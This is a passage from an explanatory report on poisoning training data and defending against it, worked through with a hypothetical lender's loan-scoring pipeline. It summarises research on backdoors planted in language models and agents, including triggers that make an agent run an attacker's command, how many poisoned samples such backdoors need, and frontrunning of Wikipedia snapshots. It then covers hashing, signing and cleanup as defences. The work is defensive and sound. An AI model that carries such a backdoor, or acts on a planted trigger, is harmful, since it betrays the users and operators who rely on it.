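To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

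In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker who knows when a snapshot will be taken makes a malicious edit just beforehand. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but many language models train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit stays in the snapshot even if someone reverts it minutes later. When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, the site's software took a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order, so they could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. From 18 months of edit records, they estimated that about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

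"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in a Wikipedia snapshot. The estimate uses conservative assumptions about timing, but it doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive accounts. The researchers made no edits, so they did not test the full attack.

Both attacks have counterparts inside the lender. Suppose a data scientist checks the May snapshot on Monday and the training job opens it on Thursday. If someone replaced the file on Wednesday and kept its name, the job would train on data that nobody had checked. Comparing the file's hash with one recorded on Monday would reveal the switch.

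The lender's snapshot time is also predictable. An employee could change 300 loan statuses on the evening of 31 May and restore them the next morning. After the next nightly rebuild, the production table and the three stores built from it would be correct again, but the May snapshot would keep the false labels. The production database's log would contain both sets of edits, but someone would have to check it to find them.

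For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested taking snapshots in random order, or holding each one back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. The lender could similarly delay training by a few days and review any labels that changed in production soon after the snapshot.

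### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest datasets the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained the larger models on proportionally more text.

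The researchers were trying to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text the rest of the time.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models. The result was similar for fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

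One likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against the backdoor, however many there are. The invented employer in the fraud ring's applications works the same way.

The experiments covered only simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

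*SilentCall* (2026) suggests that 250 poisoned examples are not always enough to create a backdoor. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a small model secretly misuse its software tools. No run produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

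Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more complicated backdoor that would make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the text for a 4-billion-parameter model and then trained it further on clean data. When a request included a certain kind of ordinary folder name, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure for one of the models was 20.0%, and it fell to 1.4% when the researchers used only 2,500 poisoned documents. The 1.4% result comes from a single training run, but it shows that an attack can be very weak even with ten times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed.

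In other experiments, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used subtly biased answers to make a model favour a particular person, country or religion. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This attack changes the model's general attitude without a trigger, so clean examples may counteract it in a way they can't counteract a backdoor.

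Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports attempts to train a model to answer in German whenever a user gave the name Michael. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never did so. In datasets of 30,000 examples, the attack worked best when 30% were poisoned, producing German answers 58.7% of the time, and failed completely when all were poisoned. An auditor who trained a test model on only the suspicious rows could wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

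These results also cast doubt on OWASP's recommendation to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. This defence may work against attacks that depend on the share of poisoned data, but it is unreliable against backdoors.

Attackers who want to make a model worse in general, instead of planting a backdoor, probably do need a large share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with matching models trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text, and found that the relative increase roughly followed

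Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. The same number of corrupted documents therefore does less damage in a larger collection.

Some types of model are also quite resistant to wrong labels. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), changing 20% of the labels in a collection of handwritten digits cut accuracy by about 7 percentage points for logistic regression, a simple model common in credit scoring. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points. To reach 20%, an attacker would have to change 2 million of the lender's labels, which somebody would surely notice.

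It is harder to say how many rows an attacker would need to plant a backdoor through the lender's table. *CatBack* (2025) tested backdoors on several tabular datasets. At the lowest poisoning rate it tested, 1%, the attacks on XGBoost succeeded about 94% to 100% of the time, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. But 1% of the lender's table is 100,000 rows. A few hundred might be enough if the result from language models carried over to tables. A model built from decision trees could in principle give a rare combination of values its own branch. CatBack didn't test rates that low, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred rows would work.

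### Forty-eight trucks

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) describes a small attack on a system that identifies vehicles by sound. The dataset has about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84% are cars and fewer than 3% are trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car" and trained the model three times. On average, the models mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

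The training set had only about 182 trucks, and Dahme mislabelled 26% of them. The paper describes this as corrupting 0.5% of the dataset, which is true but makes the attack sound more efficient than it was. To mislabel the same share of a group of 20,000 borrowers, an attacker would have to change about 5,200 labels.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper lists a version of the attack with 192 changed labels, more than the number of trucks in the training set. It also says that the original model mistook almost no trucks for cars. If so, misclassifying nearly all trucks after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Since accuracy didn't change, either the model improved on other vehicles by enough to make up the difference, or the original model was already bad at recognising trucks. A model that always answered "car" would have been right about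 84% of the time.

The general warning about accuracy is still sound. If a group makes up a share β of the test cases, getting every one of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β, as long as the model does no worse on everyone else. Suppose taxi drivers are 0.2% of the lender's applicants. A poisoned model could misjudge all of them and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which looks like normal monthly variation.

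The lender should therefore check the model's results separately for different occupations, regions and loan types. AWS also recommends running each new model and the previous one on the same test data, which would show whether taxi drivers' scores had suddenly changed. Neither check is likely to reveal a backdoor, because genuine applications rarely contain the trigger.

The test labels also have to be correct. Dahme tested the models on recordings with their original labels. If the lender created its training and test sets from the same snapshot, an attacker who altered the snapshot would have changed both, and the poisoned model would appear to be right about the taxi drivers. The lender could avoid this by taking the test labels directly from the payment records.

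### Evidence from real companies

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the training data, so the results show what poisoned data can do to a model, but not how often an attacker could get write access to a company's feature table. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the next model approves the loan. Hu and colleagues assume that the data companies use for later stages of training is usually private and safe, but the Microsoft link shows that private storage isn't always safe.

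Web and news searches found no documented case of someone poisoning a company's model by altering its internal training data. The known cases, such as Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, involve data that the public can supply. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* describes another, in which a group uploaded mislabelled pictures to manipulate Google's image search. It also says that insiders sometimes add altered images to medical datasets, but it doesn't name an incident.

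Newer attempts also target public text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public comment sections as a possible route into language models' training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that discusses how to feed false information to AI systems. Misinformation of this kind once led an AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries can draw on current web pages, so this case may not have involved training data.

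Carlini and colleagues found no evidence of split-view poisoning, even though it would have been cheap and easy, when they searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The one suspicious domain they found was showing advertisements.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that internal poisoning is rare, because poisoning is harder to notice than theft. Stolen records may turn up for sale, but a poisoned model makes some bad decisions, as every model does, and a company that found false labels might blame a faulty pipeline job. Still, there is good reason to expect few attacks, because someone with secret access to the lender's feature table could make money more quickly by selling the applicants' data than by altering labels and waiting for the next model to be trained.

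The lender is probably more likely to train on wrong labels because of a bug than because of an attack. Comparing the snapshot with production would catch either, but it wouldn't show which had happened. To tell them apart, the lender needs a record of who changed the training data, what they changed and when, as AWS recommends.

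## Proving where training data came from and that it is unchanged

A record of changes to the training data is useful only if an attacker can't alter the record along with the data. To protect both, each of the lender's jobs can record what it did, compute a hash of its output, and sign the record and the hash together. The next job then checks the signature and the hash before it uses the data.

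### What to record

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a standard for provenance records. The standard's data model, *PROV-DM*, builds every record from a few parts. An entity is a thing, such as a table or a file. An activity, such as a job run, uses some entities and generates others. An agent is a person, program or organisation that bears some responsibility for an activity.

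*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of Betty, a blogger who thinks a newspaper's crime chart contains an error. Betty can use the chart's provenance to trace it to a table of regional totals, and from there to a government dataset and a list of regions. The provenance also shows that Derek, who works for a chart company, computed the totals and drew the chart. Betty then knows which inputs to check and whom to ask.

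PROV also has terms for copies and versions. If someone copies a file to another directory as a backup, the two files, which differ only in location, are "alternates". An evolving table can be one entity and each of its versions a separate entity. The lender needs this distinction because its nightly export overwrites the lake file. A record that a table came from "the lake file" is ambiguous unless it also identifies which night's version.

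PROV describes what a provenance record means, but a pipeline also needs a way to produce one. OpenLineage's *Object Model* describes an open standard in which data tools send one event when a job starts and another when it completes. Both events carry the same run identifier, and optional fields called facets add details such as the code version.

| Detail | Example for the May snapshot | What it helps the lender find out |
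|---|---|---|
| Output | May snapshot, 10 million rows, with its columns and hash | Whether a file is the one the job wrote |
| Input | Feature table, version of 31 May, with its hash | Which earlier data could have affected it |
| Run | Run identifier, scheduled time, actual start and end | Whether the job ran at an unusual time |
| Code | Version of the snapshot script and its settings | Whether someone changed the script |
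| Agent | The snapshot job's account, acting for the data engineering team | Who is responsible |
| Restrictions | Credit scoring only, with a deletion date | Whether a planned use is allowed |

A tool that assumes every output of a job came from every input can record many false links, as Meta's tracing did. OpenLineage now has a facet in which the job lists which inputs each output actually came from, down to single fields. Programs that read the facet should not add links that the job didn't list.

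OpenLineage events come from jobs, so editing the snapshot by hand may produce no event. The record would then describe the file as it was before the edit, but checking the file against its hash would reveal the change.

### Hashing the snapshot

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte value. It is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash. The snapshot job should compute and record the hash as soon as it writes the May snapshot.

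Hashing a table of the lender's size takes little time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6 GB language model. At that speed, the lender could hash its 10 GB snapshot in about 30 seconds.

A hash of the whole file shows that something has changed, but not which row. An auditor who wants to check one borrower's record would also need the whole file to recompute the hash. A Merkle tree solves both problems by hashing each row separately and combining the hashes in pairs until one is left.

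### A Merkle tree of four loans

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that keeps only the last two digits of a sum. For a row, the sum is 3 times the loan number, plus 7 times the amount in thousands, plus 11 if the borrower repaid.

| Loan | Amount | Status | Sum | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5,000 | repaid | 303 + 35 + 11 = 349 | 49 |
| 102 | 12,000 | defaulted | 306 + 84 + 0 = 390 | 90 |
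| 103 | 8,000 | repaid | 309 + 56 + 11 = 376 | 76 |
| 104 | 20,000 | repaid | 312 + 140 + 11 = 463 | 63 |

To combine a pair, add 3 times the left hash to 7 times the right hash and again keep the last two digits:

- Loans 101 and 102: 3 × 49 + 7 × 90 = 777, which gives 77
- Loans 103 and 104: 3 × 76 + 7 × 63 = 669, which gives 69
- Both pairs: 3 × 77 + 7 × 69 = 714, which gives 14

The last value, 14, is the root. If someone changes loan 102 from "defaulted" to "repaid", its hash becomes 01, the first pair's hash becomes 54 and the root becomes 45. Anyone who wrote down the original root can tell that the data has changed.

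The lender can also use the tree to prove that one row belongs to the table without showing the other three rows. Suppose an auditor has the root, 14, and the lender shows her the row for loan 103. The lender also gives her two hashes, 63 for loan 104 and 77 for the first pair. She computes 76 from the row, combines it with 63 to get 69, and combines 77 with 69 to get 14, which matches the root.

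The toy hash would be useless in practice because it has only 100 possible values. Changing the amount of loan 103 from 8,000 to 108,000 raises its sum by 700, so its hash stays at 76 and the root stays at 14. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and its outputs do not follow a pattern this simple.

### One row in 10 million

Each level of a Merkle tree has half as many hashes as the level below, so the proof needs one hash per level. Four rows need two levels. The lender's table needs 24, because 23 levels would cover only 2²³ = 8,388,608 rows. A tree with 24 levels covers up to 16,777,216 rows, and the lender fills the unused places with padding. The proof that a row belongs to the snapshot therefore contains 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes in total. The auditor also needs the row, its position in the table and the root.

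Suppose the woman with the car loan complains in October that the lender recorded her as a defaulter in March, months before she missed a payment. If an outside auditor received the root hash of the March snapshot at the time, the auditor can check what that snapshot recorded about her using her row and 768 bytes of hashes from the lender, without seeing the 10 million other applications.

One of those 24 hashes comes directly from the neighbouring applicant's row. Someone who already knew most of that row could try different incomes until the hash matched. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to each row before hashing it, and revealing the number only when it reveals the row.

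Storing the whole tree takes about 20 million hashes, or 640 MB, though the lender could instead rebuild it from the snapshot when necessary. With a stored tree, the lender can quickly find which rows someone changed. It compares the two roots, then the two hashes below each, and follows only the branches that differ. Finding 300 altered labels would take at most about 14,400 comparisons. The rows have to be in the same order in both versions, because one row inserted near the top would shift every row after it.

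Dahme, who used mislabelled trucks to show how few labels an attacker may need to change, proposes a Merkle tree as a defence. Each row's hash covers the recording's identifier, its label, the sound file and the features computed from it. Before loading any data, the training program compares the tree's root with the signed root and stops if they differ. This would have blocked the attack on the 48 trucks if the labels were still correct when the signed root was computed.

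### Signing the hash

An attacker who can replace the May snapshot may also be able to replace a hash stored next to it. To guard against this, the snapshot job can use a private key to create a digital signature covering both its record and the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can change the record or the hash without invalidating it. A certificate from a trusted authority links the public key to a particular person, job or organisation.

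In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) proposed applying this to the whole life of a dataset, starting with its creator. Their system, VAMP, adapts an earlier one for authenticating news photos and videos. They complained that people copied training data widely but rarely authenticated it with more than an MD5 hash on a website. MD5 is an old hash function, and researchers can produce two different files with the same MD5 hash.

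In VAMP, the dataset's creator writes a manifest, a signed file that describes the data and lists one or more hashes of it from the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. A small file gets one hash, and a large file can have one for each chunk, so that several processors can check it at once. The manifest for training.csv might be stored in the same directory under the name training.csv.man, or in an online service.

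Anyone who changes the data makes a new manifest that points to the manifests of the source data. The training software and the finished model also have manifests. An auditor could start with the lender's May model and follow these pointers back through the May snapshot, the feature table and the warehouse table to the lake file.

VAMP also enters each manifest or its hash in a ledger that preserves the order of entries. An attacker could backdate a signature by setting back the signer's clock, but a manifest dated 31 May that first appears in the ledger in August will look suspicious.

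Stokes and colleagues argue that statistical tests for poisoning miss attacks and raise false alarms, while a hash comparison gives a definite answer. They are right, but a hash comparison shows only whether the data has changed since someone signed it. They built their system, VAMP, as a web service but report no tests of its speed or of attacks against it.

Government agencies now recommend much the same design. The May 2025 guidance from the NSA, two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK tells organisations to:

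- sign a dataset when they take it in, and have whoever changes it later sign the new version
- store each lasting change as a new entry in a signed, append-only database, where users can add entries but not alter old ones
- use signatures that a quantum computer could not forge
- check the database's certificate whenever a training run uses it, and if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database

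The agencies accept that an organisation may have to delete old material from such a database. Their advice on quantum computers matters most for records that must remain credible for many years. Dahme warns that an attacker could save signed records today and forge new ones once a quantum computer can break the older signature methods. Dahme's design uses ML-DSA-65, a signature method that the US government standardised in 2024 to resist such attacks. The quantum threat doesn't require replacing SHA-256.

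### Checking before training

The lender's training job could make these checks each month:

1. Verify the signature on the snapshot's record, using a public key from somewhere an attacker with access to the snapshots can't change.
2. Confirm that the signer is the snapshot job and that the record is for this month. Otherwise someone could rename April's snapshot, which also has a valid signature.
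3. Compute the snapshot's hash and compare it with the one in the record.
4. Follow the record back through the feature table, warehouse table and lake file, and confirm that each job's input hash matches the previous job's output hash.
5. Stop and alert someone if any check fails.

If the job hashes the file in storage and then opens it again to train, someone could replace the file between the two reads, much as in split-view poisoning. The lender's table fits in an ordinary server's memory, so the job can load it once, hash that copy and train on it without rereading the file.

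Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to hash data as it reaches the memory of the GPU, the type of chip that trains most large models, though larger datasets may not fit there. They wanted checks fast enough to run every time, partly to guard against insiders. They cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

Training programs usually shuffle the rows, which would change the root of a Merkle tree. Sentry hashes each row and adds up the results, so the order makes no difference. The four toy hashes, 49, 90, 76 and 63, add up to 278 in any order. When someone deletes a row, the owner can subtract its hash and sign the new total without going through the whole dataset again. Sentry also keeps a separate total for each data supplier, even when the rows arrive mixed together.

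The researchers tested Sentry on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts, in batches of 32. Authentication took up 13% of the time spent loading and preparing the images, and 5% for the texts. When an ordinary processor did the hashing, those shares rose to 41% for the images and 76% for the texts. The overhead would be a smaller share of total training time.

However, Sentry can't compare its total with the signed one until the last batch has arrived. By then the model may already have trained on every row, so if the check fails, the team has to discard the model. The lender's half-minute check before training is simpler and avoids this.

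### Signed claims about a training run

To prove that a particular model was trained on a verified snapshot, the lender also needs an attestation, which is a signed statement about how someone made a dataset or model. The statement is tied to the hash of that dataset or model.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what such a statement should cover for a language model: the exact data and how the team sampled it, the code, the software packages, the settings and random seeds, the hardware, and the start and end times. The signature binds all of this to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach the same claims to a different model. The proposal uses two existing software security tools, in-toto for the statement format and Sigstore for signing.

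An automatic gate then examines each model or dataset before it enters a trusted system, and allows, quarantines or blocks it. The gate quarantines items with incomplete evidence. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate holds the model back and lists what is missing, and a person decides what to do. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a short position paper with a plan for measuring how many threats the gate would stop and how much work it would create, but no results yet. Tan and colleagues also accept that such checks can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor.

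An attestation still depends on the honesty of whoever trained the model. A data scientist could train on an altered file and sign a statement that names the approved snapshot. The lender could test the statement by repeating the run from the snapshot with the same code, settings and random seed. If training is fully repeatable and the statement is true, the new model's hash should match the original's.

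Cryptographers are working on proofs that don't require a second run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check that a calculation was correct without seeing the private data behind it. It shows that a fine-tuned model came from a given starting model and a dataset whose hashes the developer had already committed to. Checking the proof takes under 200 milliseconds, but producing it takes about 17 to 31 seconds per training step. A run of 10,000 steps would need roughly two to three and a half days if the proofs were made one after another. That would be hard to justify for a model that the lender can retrain in an hour.

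### When an old check still counts

Lenders also test their models, for example to see whether errors affect older applicants more. Repeating every test after every change is slow, so teams reuse earlier results. A signature doesn't show whether reuse is safe, because a test result from April will still have a valid signature in June even if the model it describes is no longer in use.

*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out when a team can rely on an earlier test result. The result must be a pass, recent enough, and signed by someone with the authority to certify it. The rules for the test and the intended use of the model must not have changed, and every input on the test's list must still have the same hash.

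One experiment tested three automatic release gates against nine faults and manipulations. A gate that trusted the program choosing which tests to run stopped only one of them. A gate that checked for signed, passing results under the current policy stopped three. It accepted, for example, a fairness result for an old dataset and a test result that the model's own developers had signed. A gate that enforced all the conditions stopped eight.

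In the ninth case, someone had changed the definition of the groups compared in a fairness test, but the definition wasn't listed as one of the test's inputs. The hashes of all the listed inputs matched, so the gate accepted the old result.

To find out how often such lists are incomplete, the researchers replayed 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes) from 714 public pipelines that use DVC, a tool that reruns a step only when one of its listed inputs has changed. They treated each step as a test.

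| Rule for rerunning steps | Steps rerun | Commits that reused a step despite changed code or settings | Same, counting changes to software packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed inputs only (DVC) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also the code that each step imports | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also software packages | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of the work, but 31% of the pipelines reused an outdated step at least once. Most of these mistakes were probably harmless. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and confirmed a missing input in 36, but the change had plausibly affected the result in only 14. That would be about 1.2% of all commits. Steps that evaluate a model were the most likely to be out of date. This matters because a company would use their results to approve a release.

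One of the pipelines values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, a developer corrected a line of the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of keeping them at 1 or above. The line affected statistics on how evenly the model treats different homes. The pipeline did not list its scripts as inputs, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. The replay found outdated steps in 83 of the 264 commits before the developers added the scripts to the list in August 2024, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

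The 3.3% figure is at best a rough guide for a lender, because many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, and a company may list its inputs more carefully, or less. The researchers also tried to rerun 40 flagged steps to see whether the output changed, but only three gave usable comparisons, and the output differed in one. Automatically adding imported code to the list of inputs removed most of the known errors and increased the work by less than two percentage points, so the lender should do at least that before it reuses a test.

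Rerunning a random sample of the reused steps worked less well. Rerunning 10% of them and listing each missing input found cut the number of affected commits by at most 22%, because developers kept adding new files without listing them.

### Data delivered to outsiders

The lender has no signed record of the file its third analyst uploaded to a vendor. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) describes a system that would have created one. The system is meant for companies that sell regular deliveries of training data, and it keeps its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that neither the seller nor the buyer controls.

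The seller first registers a hash of the dataset. After the buyer downloads it, both sign a delivery record so that neither can later deny the delivery. If the buyer trains a model on the data, it registers the model's hash with a link to that delivery, and if it passes the model on, the recipient signs too. A buyer that registers no model within an agreed period doesn't get the next delivery. Oda reasons that unused data can still leak but benefits nobody.

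A full round of these records costs about $13 on the main Ethereum blockchain, or $0.13 on a rollup, a cheaper network built on top of it. The data itself never goes on the blockchain.

Each buyer also gets a slightly different copy, which helps the seller trace leaks. For a table of locations, the system shifts every coordinate by a small random amount that depends on the buyer. In simulations with 50 buyers, 40 leaked rows were enough to identify the leaker every time, provided the leaker had added no more noise than the seller. The lender could make similar small changes to incomes, though not to application numbers or repayment labels.

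A match proves only that the file came from the buyer or the seller, because the seller made the buyer's copy and could leak it too. Oda argues that a seller can't frame a buyer, since the buyer signed the hash of its own copy, but that signature doesn't show which of them leaked the file. The registered models are also weak evidence. The system can't tell whether a hash belongs to a real model, as Oda acknowledges, and at the quoted prices a buyer could register a meaningless hash for about four cents. Oda is an inventor on the patent behind the delivery rule. The signed delivery record would be the most useful part for the lender, because it would show which vendor received which file and when, even after the analyst had left.

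### What a valid signature can't show

The attacks on the lender's data differ in whether they happen before or after a job signs its output.

| What happens | Would the checks before training catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the May snapshot after the job signs it | Yes |
| Someone edits the feature table just before the snapshot | Yes, if the snapshot job checks the table against the feature job's signed hash |
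| Someone changes the feature code | Only if the training job accepts approved code versions and rejects others |
| An employee changes 300 loan statuses in production on the evening of 31 May | No |
| A fraud ring files applications that name an invented employer | No |
| A thief signs an altered snapshot with the snapshot job's key | No |

In the production edit and the fraud ring's applications, the data is already false when the first job signs it. The NSA and its partners say that signed metadata for photos and other media likewise helps people judge where something came from but can't show that it is true. The lender could have its loan software sign each application on arrival. That would protect the application from later edits, but the applicant could still have lied about her income. If the lender later discovers the lie, it can use its provenance records to find the snapshots and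 models that the false application reached.

Legitimate changes also alter hashes. Putting dates into one format changes the hash of every affected row, and nobody can tell from two hashes whether a cleaning job or an attacker made the change. Each job therefore needs its own signed record of the input hash, the code and the output hash. With three nightly jobs, and twelve snapshots and twelve training runs a year, the lender would produce about 1,100 records annually. They would take up little space, since Sentry's signed statement for one hash is 558 bytes.

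An auditor can then rerun a job on the same input and check whether the output hash matches. This works only if the same input always produces identical output. A job that stamps each row with the current time, or writes rows in whatever order they finish, will produce a different hash each time even though the loans are the same. The lender can fix this by sorting the rows and leaving the timestamps out of the hash.

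The most serious weakness is a dishonest or compromised signer. Stokes and colleagues assume that the certificate authorities and their own service are secure, and both Mukhopadhyay and Nalla and Oda assume that nobody steals the signing keys. Those are large assumptions, given how many working keys have turned up in public datasets. A thief with the snapshot job's key can alter the May snapshot, sign it again and pass every check. An append-only log would show two signed versions for May, but someone would have to inspect the log to notice.

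A data engineer who runs the snapshot job can tamper with the data without stealing a key, by changing the labels just before the job hashes them. The signature will still be genuine. To guard against this, the lender could have another team rebuild the snapshot from the signed feature table, using its own account and key, and train only if both teams sign the same hash. If each key had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of both leaking that year would be 1 in 10,000.

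## Correcting and deleting records in every copy

Signatures and hashes help the lender work out which data went into a model, but they don't remove any of it. The lender needs to know where every copy is, both to keep bad rows out of its next model after a poisoning attack and to delete a borrower's data everywhere when the borrower uses the legal right to erasure.

### Cleaning up after the fraud ring

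Suppose the ring with the fictitious employer filed 300 small loan applications in early January and repaid every loan. On 5 January of the next year, a loan officer looking into several large unpaid loans discovers that the employer doesn't exist. The 300 rows have been in the table all year, so the secondary stores hold 5,400 copies of them, and the lender has trained twelve models on them. The lender could respond as follows.

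1. Pause the nightly jobs and the monthly training run while people investigate.
2. List the affected application numbers. A search for the employer's name finds these 300, but the ring may have invented a second employer, so the lender should also look for shared addresses, phone numbers and bank accounts.
3. Follow the lineage forwards from the production table to the 18 copies and the twelve models.
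4. Put the 300 numbers on an exclusion list, and have the cleaning job drop those rows every night before it writes the warehouse table.
5. Rebuild the warehouse table, the feature table and the December snapshot without the rows, sign the new versions and retrain.
6. Search the rebuilt stores for the 300 numbers. Then score pairs of test applications that differ only in the employer, to check that the invented name no longer helps.

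The rows stay in the production database because the loans were really made, and the accountants and the police will need the records. The lender should also keep the original snapshots as evidence, where the training job can't read them. If someone had instead changed the labels of 300 genuine loans, the lender would restore the correct labels from its payment records, since dropping the rows would lose 300 real defaults.

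Rolling back to one of the old models that AWS recommends keeping is faster than retraining, but it works only if that model is clean. After a label change in mid-May, the lender could return to its April model, although that model's training data would lack the following eight months. The ring's rows are in all twelve snapshots, so the lender would need a model from the year before. Since retraining takes about an hour, the lender could instead send applications to loan officers until the new model is ready. It would also have to review loans that the poisoned models had already approved.

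### How a missed copy brings the rows back

Suppose the team skips the exclusion list and deletes the 300 rows only from the feature table and the December snapshot, because the model reads nothing else.

| Time | Event | Ring's rows in the feature table |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January, afternoon | The team deletes the rows and retrains | 0 |
| 6 January, night | The feature job rebuilds its table from the warehouse | 300 |
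| 31 January | The snapshot job copies the feature table | 300 |
| 1 February | The training job fits a new model to the January snapshot | 300 |

The model from 6 January is clean and passes every test, but the February model is poisoned again, although nobody has attacked the lender a second time. The signature checks still pass because authorised jobs wrote every file. Deleting the rows from the warehouse as well would not help, because the next load would fetch them from the lake, and the export would fetch them from production.

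Deletions don't always reach downstream copies either. The lender's jobs rebuild whole tables, so a row deleted from production disappears from the lake file, warehouse table and feature table the next night. A job that fetched only changed rows would miss the deletion, because the row would no longer be there to fetch, and the warehouse would keep the old copy indefinitely. Change data capture records deletions, but the loading job has to apply them. Storage software that keeps old versions of a table, such as Iceberg, also keeps the deleted row until someone removes those versions.

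### Tracing a strange decision to its training rows

The loan officer had an employer's name to search for. If the lender knew only that its model had wrongly approved an applicant, it would have to find the training rows responsible. It could retrain without one row, see how the applicant's score changed, and repeat this for every row. At an hour per run, 10 million runs would take more than 1,100 years. Even then, the lender would probably miss the ring, because removing one of 300 similar rows hardly changes the score.

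Influence functions estimate how removing a row would change a model, without retraining it. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues started from a single poisoned test example and found that even the most advanced influence functions did not reliably trace the attack to the poisoned data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports much better results with a method that uses a language model's internal representations. The researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, and the method identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision.

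The ring's rows would be much harder to find, because they make up only 0.003% of the table. A method that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of genuine rows would flag about 10,000 of them along with the ring's 300. Loan data is also unbalanced, since most borrowers repay. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that two earlier tracing methods do worse on unbalanced data. One of them, Poison Forensics, repeatedly clusters the training examples and prunes the clusters to isolate the examples that caused a given error.

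Another difficulty is that the ring's labels are true, because it did repay the loans. *UTrace* (2024) describes a tool that traces poisoning to the data owner who supplied it. Attacks that left the labels correct were harder to trace than attacks with false labels.

An investigator also has to choose how to measure the fault, for example by how strongly the model favours the wrong answer or how badly it does on the right one. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compares such measures with the model and training data held fixed. The choice of measure changed which examples were flagged as suspects, and the best measure for one tracing method was not the best for another. The lender should therefore treat a tracing method's output as a list of rows to check against payment records.

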